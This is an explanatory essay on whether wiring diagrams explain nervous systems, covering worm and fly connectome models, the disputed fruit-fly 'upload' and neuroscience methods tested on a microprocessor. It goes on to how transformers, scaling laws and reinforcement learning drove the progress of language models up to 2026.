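A signal can take many routes through a network, so comparing responses with single connections doesn't fully test the map. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome, basing the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and its sign on the genes active in the cells. They switched on the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those measured in real worms. The simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. They then fitted the strengths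 and signs to the measurements without adding any new connections, which improved the match, but it was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons can release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues switched it on. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, three types of neuron that had responded strongly to RID responded weakly or not at all. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, often within seconds, and even a perfectly accurate wiring map would not show these links.

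The experiment has limits. The worms were awake but held still, and the added genes slowed them to less than a fifth of normal speed even when they were free to move. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about how neurons behave instead of from the map.

Later work supports this last suspicion. Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues, from the same laboratory, trained a model on part of the atlas's recordings and used it to predict the rest. They allowed signals to travel only along connections in the map. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the model captured responses between neurons with a direct connection and between neurons without one, often through complicated indirect routes. It did badly when the team scrambled the map or let signals travel anywhere. So the map contains a lot of information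 about how signals flow, but the team needed recordings from living worms to extract it. The biologist Hannes Buelow, who was not involved, pointed out that the causes remain hidden inside the model. Nobody has yet used its predictions to explain what the worm's circuits do.

Another model, described in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, covers a core group of neurons that help control whether the worm moves forwards or backwards. When nothing stimulates them, the simulated neurons for forward movement settle at higher activity than those for reversing, which fits another study's evidence that the worm's network favours moving forwards.

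The article in Asterisk argues that researchers can now collect the data OpenWorm lacked. New microscopes can film every neuron in the worm's head as it fires, and machine learning can search these films for equations that describe each cell and connection. The plan would require thousands of worms, partly because the same neuron differs from one animal to another. The atlas shows that large-scale measurement is practical but may not yield a single set of numbers, because one neuron's response to another often varied between trials and between worms, and sometimes even changed sign. A faithful model might have to include whatever causes this variation, such as hunger or recent experience.

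### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

The FlyWire connectome covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in an adult fruit fly's brain. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects that scientists will often know far more about a nervous system's structure than its function. He used the fly's wiring to predict that six types of cell in its visual system help it see shapes by signalling the angles of edges.

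*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple simulation of almost the whole fly brain. Each of its 127,400 neurons has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts and leaks back to that level after any disturbance. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and this raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to. The size of the change depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and its direction depends on which chemical the first neuron probably releases. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier work or the connectome.

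Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When they switched on the virtual sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired every time. After they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

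They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. It lifted for ten of the 11 types that the model predicted would lift it, and for four of the 95 that the model predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting no lift every time would have been right for 87%. The ten hits out of 11 are more impressive, since 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that worked. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this test.

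One of the model's predictions contradicted what biologists had believed. Taste neurons called Ir94e respond to low levels of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it, but in the model they made MN9 fire less. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in real flies. As the model had predicted, the flies were less likely to reach for weak sugar water but still reached for strong sugar water.

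The model also did well on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, though one might expect both to from the synapse counts. Recordings from real flies confirmed the model's result. In the model, three other neurons seem to block the second group's signal, but nobody has tested that in a fly.

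The model's mistakes also have plausible causes. Its neurons are silent until activated, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real fly, a neuron may trigger feeding by quieting another neuron that was holding feeding back, which the model cannot reproduce. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, and it failed to identify the role of a neuron that seems to rely on them.

These results are close to an explanation in Thompson's sense, because researchers can use the model to predict the effect of silencing or activating a particular neuron. However, Shiu and colleagues chose two behaviours for which biologists already knew which neurons carry the signal in and which carry the command out. For most of the brain, researchers would not know which neurons to stimulate or which to read as the output.

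### Adding the task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, got the missing numbers by assuming what a circuit was for. Their model had 45,669 neurons, of 64 types that help the fly detect movement, and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome determined which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Cells of the same type had the same properties, so only 734 numbers remained unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The researchers set these without any recordings of neural activity, using backpropagation to train the network to work out how things were moving in video clips.

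They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the ten versions, taken together, were right about all 32. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells as detectors of movement in particular directions, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction.

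When the team kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the network still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well, but responses to direction badly. When they trained the network with only a rough map of which cell types connect, its predictions were also poor. Good predictions required both the detailed wiring and the task, which belongs to Marr's top level. The modellers could specify the task because biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. For a circuit whose purpose is unknown, they would have to guess the task, and a network trained on a wrong guess might still learn to perform it.

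### The fly "upload"

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the American company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandy arena, cleaning itself and eating, beside flickering points of light that represented its neurons. A few days later Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, said the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, described the fly's behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted the work with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

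Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. Shiu had joined the company, and his model was the main part of the brain. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its second version came with virtual eyes and antennae, as EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* explains. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converted events such as a leg touching sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then updated the brain, read the activity of a few output neurons, and converted that activity into commands for the body.

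| In the video | What produced it |
|---|---|
| The fly begins to clean itself or eat | Shiu's model, after virtual dust or sugar activated its sensory neurons |
| The fly turns or speeds up | A few neurons in Shiu's model, with effects that Eon's team set by hand |
| The legs take realistic steps | Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies |
| Visual neurons light up | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on behaviour |

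The connectome linked sugar to eating and dust to cleaning, and Shiu's shuffling experiment suggests that the fly would not have eaten if its wiring had been scrambled. But the connectome did not move the legs. In a real fly, much of that work happens in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon had not modelled. Eon compared its approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This approach is a sensible way to get a virtual fly moving, but it leaves out most of what a brain emulation is supposed to copy.

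Eon Systems called the visual activity "decorative" and said it had chosen some of the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, but the model used only a handful. It also mostly left out learning, hunger and hormones. The company warned against treating the model as proof that structure alone could produce all of a fly's behaviour.

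The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected to how Eon had presented the work. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it argued that a body with walking built in can turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step. The setting was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wanted tests of whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, both during tasks and outside them. For example, a group of neurons in the fly acts as a compass, and an emulation's compass should turn as the animal turns. The 95% accuracy mentioned in Eon's announcement matches the result of Shiu's 106-cell test, which checked only whether the proboscis lifted, so it is not evidence against this objection.

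### A worm brain in a fly body

In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed that realistic movement proves little about the brain behind it. They connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly, which then walked very much like a real one. Yet the worm has no legs and moves by wriggling, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

A team at the Janelia Research Campus had helped to develop the fly's virtual body. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how the team had already made it walk and fly realistically with a network trained on the movements of real flies, without using a connectome. In the sphinx, 148 sensors measured the angles of the fly's legs and body and how fast they were changing. The program mixed these measurements at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.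 Activity spread through the worm's network, whose connections stayed fixed. A second network, called the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. Only the decoder learned, through a program that rewarded it for matching the recorded movements of real flies.

Walking is rhythmic, so the signals from the legs rise and fall with each stride. As they spread through the worm's neurons, they become many rhythmic signals, some lagging behind others. A decoder can combine these into the rhythm for each joint. For instance, adding a sine wave to a copy that lags it by a quarter of a cycle produces a wave that lags the first by an eighth, and changing the proportions changes the lag. With dozens of signals and plenty of training, the decoder could learn to produce a walking gait even if the worm's wiring had nothing to do with walking.

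Brunton and colleagues wrote that a network with random connections would have worked equally well. This is likely, because engineers have long trained decoders on the activity of random networks, a method called reservoir computing. But Brunton and colleagues didn't test the claim, and one of the paper's reviewers asked them to replace the connectome with a random or shuffled network and see whether the fly still walked. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might be helping, since wriggling, like walking, is rhythmic, and the same test would help to settle that.

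Eon's fly used the connectome to choose between behaviours, while the sphinx used it only to supply signals to a decoder, so the sphinx doesn't show that Eon's brain model was useless. But the realistic walking that made Eon's video striking came from the controllers, and it would have looked the same with almost any brain model that sent the right few commands.

A third reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. One way to find out is to scramble the wiring. Doing so ruined the feeding behaviour in Shiu's model and the predictions in Creamer's, so the real connections contributed to those results. Shiu's experiments on living flies were a stronger test, because the model had to predict correctly what would happen when researchers interfered with a particular cell. A walking video doesn't test a model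 in either of these ways.

### A radio and a microprocessor

Even with an accurate wiring diagram and unlimited recordings, researchers still need methods for turning the data into an explanation. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik questioned his own field's methods in an essay titled *Can a biologist fix a radio?* *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells it. An engineer would trace the radio's components and draw a circuit diagram. A biologist would take a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each and note what went wrong. If the radios began to buzz, the biologist would conclude that the transistor was necessary for normal sound, which is true but doesn't explain how a radio works.

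Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar with a real chip, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari VCS games console. The Visual6502 project had dissolved the casing with hot acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The resulting wiring diagram was in effect a connectome, and it was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

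Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

A program that looks for types of neuron in a connectome sorted the transistors in part of the microprocessor into several types by their wiring, including some that hold information and some that control the registers. These groups reflected real differences in how the transistors were connected, though physically the transistors were all of one type. The groups didn't show how the transistors worked together to carry out an instruction.

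Next, they disabled each transistor in turn, as a biologist might damage parts of a brain, and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 stopped two, and any one of 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of the other 1,565 made no difference. The 186 do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and no transistor is specialised for a game, although a neuroscientist might be tempted to call one of the 186 a Donkey Kong transistor. If only one of the three programs needs a certain operation while starting up, breaking the circuit for that operation will stop only that program.

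Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning, as Hubel and Wiesel had done in the cat's cortex. They treated each transistor's switches from off to on as spikes and compared them with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five they examined had a direct role in setting it. Their activity probably correlated with brightness because both changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

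Other methods looked for patterns across many transistors. Pairs of transistors hardly seemed related, even though larger groups were clearly coordinated. Averaging activity over regions of the chip revealed rhythms very like those recorded from brains. Neuroscientists often take such rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they were side effects of its calculations.

They also applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the future activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it did not detect the influence in the opposite direction. Even a perfect result would have shown only which regions affect which others, without the calculations that connect them.

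Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction, which tries to describe the activity of thousands of units with a few patterns. If 1,000 transistors all switch in time with one signal, for example, the method can replace their 1,000 records with that signal and a number for each transistor that shows how strongly it follows the signal. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders to six patterns and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

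These signals are real and important, but almost everything in the chip follows the clock, whatever the chip is computing. The patterns that account for the most activity may not distinguish an addition from a subtraction. The method also looks for simple sums of patterns, while a logic gate's output depends on a combination of inputs. The recordings covered only the games' start-up, so they may not have captured some of the chip's abilities.

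### The objection that chips are unlike brains

Chips and brains differ in many ways, so a method that fails on one might succeed on the other. Brains evolved, and their neurons are slow and work in parallel, whereas people designed the 6502 to perform one operation at a time at great speed. A neuron may have thousands of inputs, compared with a transistor's three terminals. Brains can also tolerate damage that would stop a chip, and brain areas may be specialised enough for tuning to be more informative.

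Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but replied that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time and is far smaller. Brains also have rhythms, and areas that look specialised often contain cells with very different responses. They saw little reason to expect any of the methods to reveal more about a brain than about the chip.

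That reply is convincing about rhythms and correlations, since patterns like those in a brain also arose in the chip, which works quite differently. It is less convincing about damage. Jonas and Kording said that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition. Shiu's team did something close to this in the fly. They studied one reflex with a known input and output, and silencing single neurons gave them useful predictions. Whether these methods work may depend less on the kind of system than on how narrowly researchers define the behaviour they want to explain.

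Jonas and Kording also thought better theories would have helped. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. As with the fly's motion detectors, it helps to have an idea of the computation before looking for it in the wiring.

### Lindsay's proposal

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed artificial networks as a better stand-in for the brain than a microprocessor. Like brains, they learn their tasks, and they are as open to inspection as a simulated chip. If researchers fail to explain a network, they can't attribute the failure to an unrecorded brain region or a change in mood.

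Lindsay considers it an advantage that, unlike with the 6502, nobody knows the right answer. People who already know how a chip works may give a method credit for an explanation they supplied themselves. They may also design methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expect. She would instead judge a method by whether it suggests an experiment and whether the experiment comes out as predicted.

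Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits despite different kinds of visual noise. A form of dimensionality reduction might divide the activity in one layer into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If this division is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. Lindsay would give the method the lowest grade if it found nothing interpretable, a slightly higher one if it offered only a rough intuition, a better one if it suggested a clear experiment, and the highest if the experiment worked. She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, so that failures don't go unreported.

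The proposal doesn't cover every method. Standard artificial networks have no brain rhythms and give the same response each time to the same input, so researchers can't use them to test methods that rely on rhythms or random variation without adding these features. A method could also work on networks trained by backpropagation but fail on brains that learned in some other way. Lindsay suggests checking for this by training networks with more biologically plausible rules.

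Since Hubel and Wiesel, neuroscientists have often assumed that a neuron that responds strongly and selectively to particular stimuli must be important for the task. Studies of artificial networks reviewed by Lindsay cast doubt on this assumption. They found that selectivity mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and that networks with more selective units sometimes performed worse.

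## Language models and capability from scale

A large language model is a very large network that engineers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. They could do this without a theory of what the network would learn. Modellers of the worm and the fly had wiring diagrams but had to find the connection strengths some other way. The builders of a language model have both, because they choose the wiring and their computers store the strength of every connection.

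### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a huge amount of text.

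Nobody has to label the examples, since the text already contains the answers. The task also doesn't specify how the network should find them. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a network could memorise the product or learn to multiply, and the loss would be the same.

### The transformer

Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it at Google for translation and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their system had one half that read a sentence and another that wrote its translation, and most language models keep only the writing half.

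The network first looks up a list of numbers for each token, with 512 numbers per list in the original standard version. It adds a second list that depends on the token's position, to mark word order. Each layer then receives one list per token and outputs a list of the same length for each.

A layer's first step, attention, moves information between tokens. From each token's list of numbers, the layer calculates three shorter lists, called the query, key and value. It compares a token's query with the key of every token up to that point by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products to get a score. It then scales down the scores, converts them into proportions that sum to 1, and uses these as weights to average the tokens' values.

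In the text "The dog chased the cat because it", the scaled scores for "it" might be 2 with "dog", 1 with "cat" and 0 with "chased", ignoring the other words. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each result by their total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of the information that reaches "it" comes from "dog". No programmer told the network to link pronouns with nouns, because the queries and keys depend on weights learned in training. Each layer of the original model ran this calculation eight times in parallel with different weights and combined the results.

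The layer's second step processes each token's list separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and reduces the result to 512 again. After each of the two steps, the layer adds the result to the list that step started with, so later layers still receive the earlier information. After the final layer, the network turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

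Earlier translation networks mostly read one word at a time, so each step depended on the one before, and information from a word 50 places back had to pass through 50 steps. Attention connects any two words in a single step, and during training it can process all positions at once. Vaswani and colleagues justified their design by these advantages and by the amount of calculation per layer. Their larger model beat the best earlier English–German systems after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

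### What the design owes to brain science

A month later, four researchers at DeepMind argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) that AI research had gained a great deal from the study of brains. They did not discuss the transformer, but some of their examples apply to it. The use of lists of numbers to represent words owes much to the psychologists and neuroscientists who worked with Rumelhart in the 1980s. Dropout, which Vaswani and colleagues used, randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It was partly inspired by the randomness of real neurons. They also linked attention to research on how the visual system concentrates on one part of a scene at a time.

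Anthony Zador and others have since promoted a research programme called NeuroAI. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as a real animal does. They chose this test partly to shift attention away from language and games, where AI was already strong.

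Attention in transformers is only weakly linked to attention in brains. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who helped introduce attention into machine translation in 2014, later said the idea came from school translation exercises, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that a transformer's attention measures how strongly pairs of words are related, which isn't what most neuroscientists mean by the word. Transformer attention also multiplies one set of activities by another, an awkward operation for neurons, which are usually modelled as multiplying activities by fixed weights. The transformer dropped the internal loops that earlier language networks had borrowed from brains.

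Anthony Zador called the transformer "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*. He attributed the transformer's success to how well it suits graphics processors.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues included psychology, and they wanted biology to be "a guide, not a strict requirement". By that standard, neuroscience contributed a lot to AI, including artificial neurons and much of reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards. But no one needed to know how a brain produces a sentence to develop these ideas.

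### The 2020 scaling law

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When there was plenty of data, the loss closely followed a simple formula:

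L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights, excluding those that convert tokens into lists of numbers. The loss is proportional to N to the power −0.076. Having ten times as many weights lowers the loss by about 16%, because 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with a billion weights and 1.99 for one with ten billion, so the typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from about 9% to 14%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

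The arrangement of the weights hardly affected the loss. A network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Engineers could therefore estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it, without first finding the best shape for the network. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its particles. They said they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of why the formulas held.

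### How later work corrected it

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. For ten times the computing power, their results suggested using 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that weights and data should instead grow equally, each by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It used as much computing power as the 280-billion-weight Gopher but four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

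Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the disagreement mainly to the small size of the 2020 models and the decision to leave some weights out of the count. The 2020 formula also lets the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. The corrected version, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examines, adds a minimum loss, E:

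L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β come from experiments. Increasing the number of weights, N, tenfold shrinks only the middle term of the loss. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, and α and β are similar. If they are equal, the loss for a given amount of computation is lowest when the last two terms are equal. The best ratio of tokens to weights is then (B/A)^(1/α). If α is 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, this ratio is 20 tokens per weight.

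Companies often use far more data than this because a small model is cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial theory of these laws. It starts from the fact that words far apart are only weakly related. A network needs more text to distinguish a weak relationship from chance, so extra data lets it use words from further back. The theory predicts how fast the loss falls from two measurements of the text: how quickly these relationships weaken with distance, and how much each extra word of context helps. The predictions matched experiments with small models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. The theory assumes that the network quickly learns to use the context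 within its reach, but doesn't explain how.

### Why the loss doesn't reveal skills

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Its skills were harder to predict. One test revealed the outcome of a bet, then asked whether the bet had been sensible given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

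A smoothly falling loss can hide new skills because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives the right answers rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.3, but the average falls by only 0.00023. Gradual improvement can also look sudden when a task has many steps. If a task has ten steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds on 60%, and at 99% on 90%.

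Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them. On others it got worse, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Performance on one multiple-choice test rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. The models tested were much smaller than today's, so the share of tasks with predictable improvement may be different for the largest models.

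*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging finding, that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Loss is therefore a useful gauge of ability once researchers have tested models at that loss, but they can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a loss no model has reached.

Experts also underestimated language models. Zador told Middlebrooks that until the week he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model could be any good without some connection to the physical world. He then looked for questions that would expose this weakness, such as what would go wrong with shoelaces made of uncooked spaghetti. An early version failed, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length.

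### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from further training after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple case in January 2025. Its model, R1-Zero, wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward for each, based mainly on the final answer. Training then favoured the solutions that earned more than the group's average. Comparing each reward with the average resembles the prediction errors of dopamine neurons.

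R1-Zero's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, habits that the engineers had not specified when they set the reward.

Longer answers help because each token gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and continue. A model can also use more computing power by attempting the same problem many times. When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer from 64 tries, the model's score rose to 86.7% with no change to the weights.

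Models have kept growing. OpenAI first trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Sina's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026). AI systems also do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors.

### Capability in 2026

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, so this access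 probably doesn't explain the progress.

Models have also produced new mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. He had found it with Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI published new results by AI on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

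Such announcements don't show how often models fail, so in *FrontierMath Erdős* Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and interest, so solving even a few of them is new research.

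Results also depend on how people run a model. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on a partly private set of puzzles, with a standard set-up that lets the model keep notes.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this kind of success is typical of AI because general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human understanding of a problem. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Programs using search and learning succeeded at Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods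 based on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues that general methods eventually outperform those built on human knowledge because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, he argues, but it takes up researchers' time and makes programs harder to scale. He considers the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", so he thinks designers should build in only methods for discovering those contents. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computing power.

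One objection is that successful networks contain human ideas. Sutton conceded that vision networks build in repeated local detectors, as AlexNet did. But later evidence favours him. In 2020 Google researchers cut photographs into patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer did worse than networks with built-in local detectors when trained on 1.3 million photographs, but slightly better when trained on about 300 million.

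Language models also get much human knowledge from their training text. You On AI Field Guide's *The Bitter Lesson* mentions historians who argue that scaled systems absorbed this knowledge instead of defeating it. Sutton would not count that as full success, since he wanted machines that "can discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered. Reinforcement learning brings language models closer to his goal, but they still start from human writing.

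The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to those that search and learning have solved. Sutton's examples all have an easy way to score an attempt. A chess game has a winner, and a recording of speech has a correct transcript. There is no such score for a theory of how a brain works, so Sutton's examples are weak evidence about whether more computing power would produce one.

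The lesson also leaves out that the builders of language models needed to understand how networks learn and what computer chips do well, even though they didn't need to understand how language works. Vaswani and colleagues scaled down their attention scores because they suspected that large ones would make the gradients too small for learning. Lourie and colleagues note that neural networks used to be notoriously hard to train, and became reliable as researchers learned how to design and adjust them.

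### What the builders know

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares building a model to growing a plant on a trellis. He says developers set the basic architecture, the type of data and the training method, but the model's internal mechanisms emerge from these choices and are poorly understood.

Developers know a lot about how a language model is built. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of weights in a standard transformer as roughly 12 × layers × width², where the width is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion weights. Each new token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or roughly 350 billion operations. OpenAI could print out every one of these operations, but the printout would not explain how GPT-3 keeps track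 of who is speaking in a story, or whether it adds two numbers by a general method or a collection of special cases.

Even the top of Marr's three levels, which describes the task a system performs, is only partly specified for language models. The first stage of training rewards predicting the next token, but that doesn't specify what a network has to compute to continue a proof.

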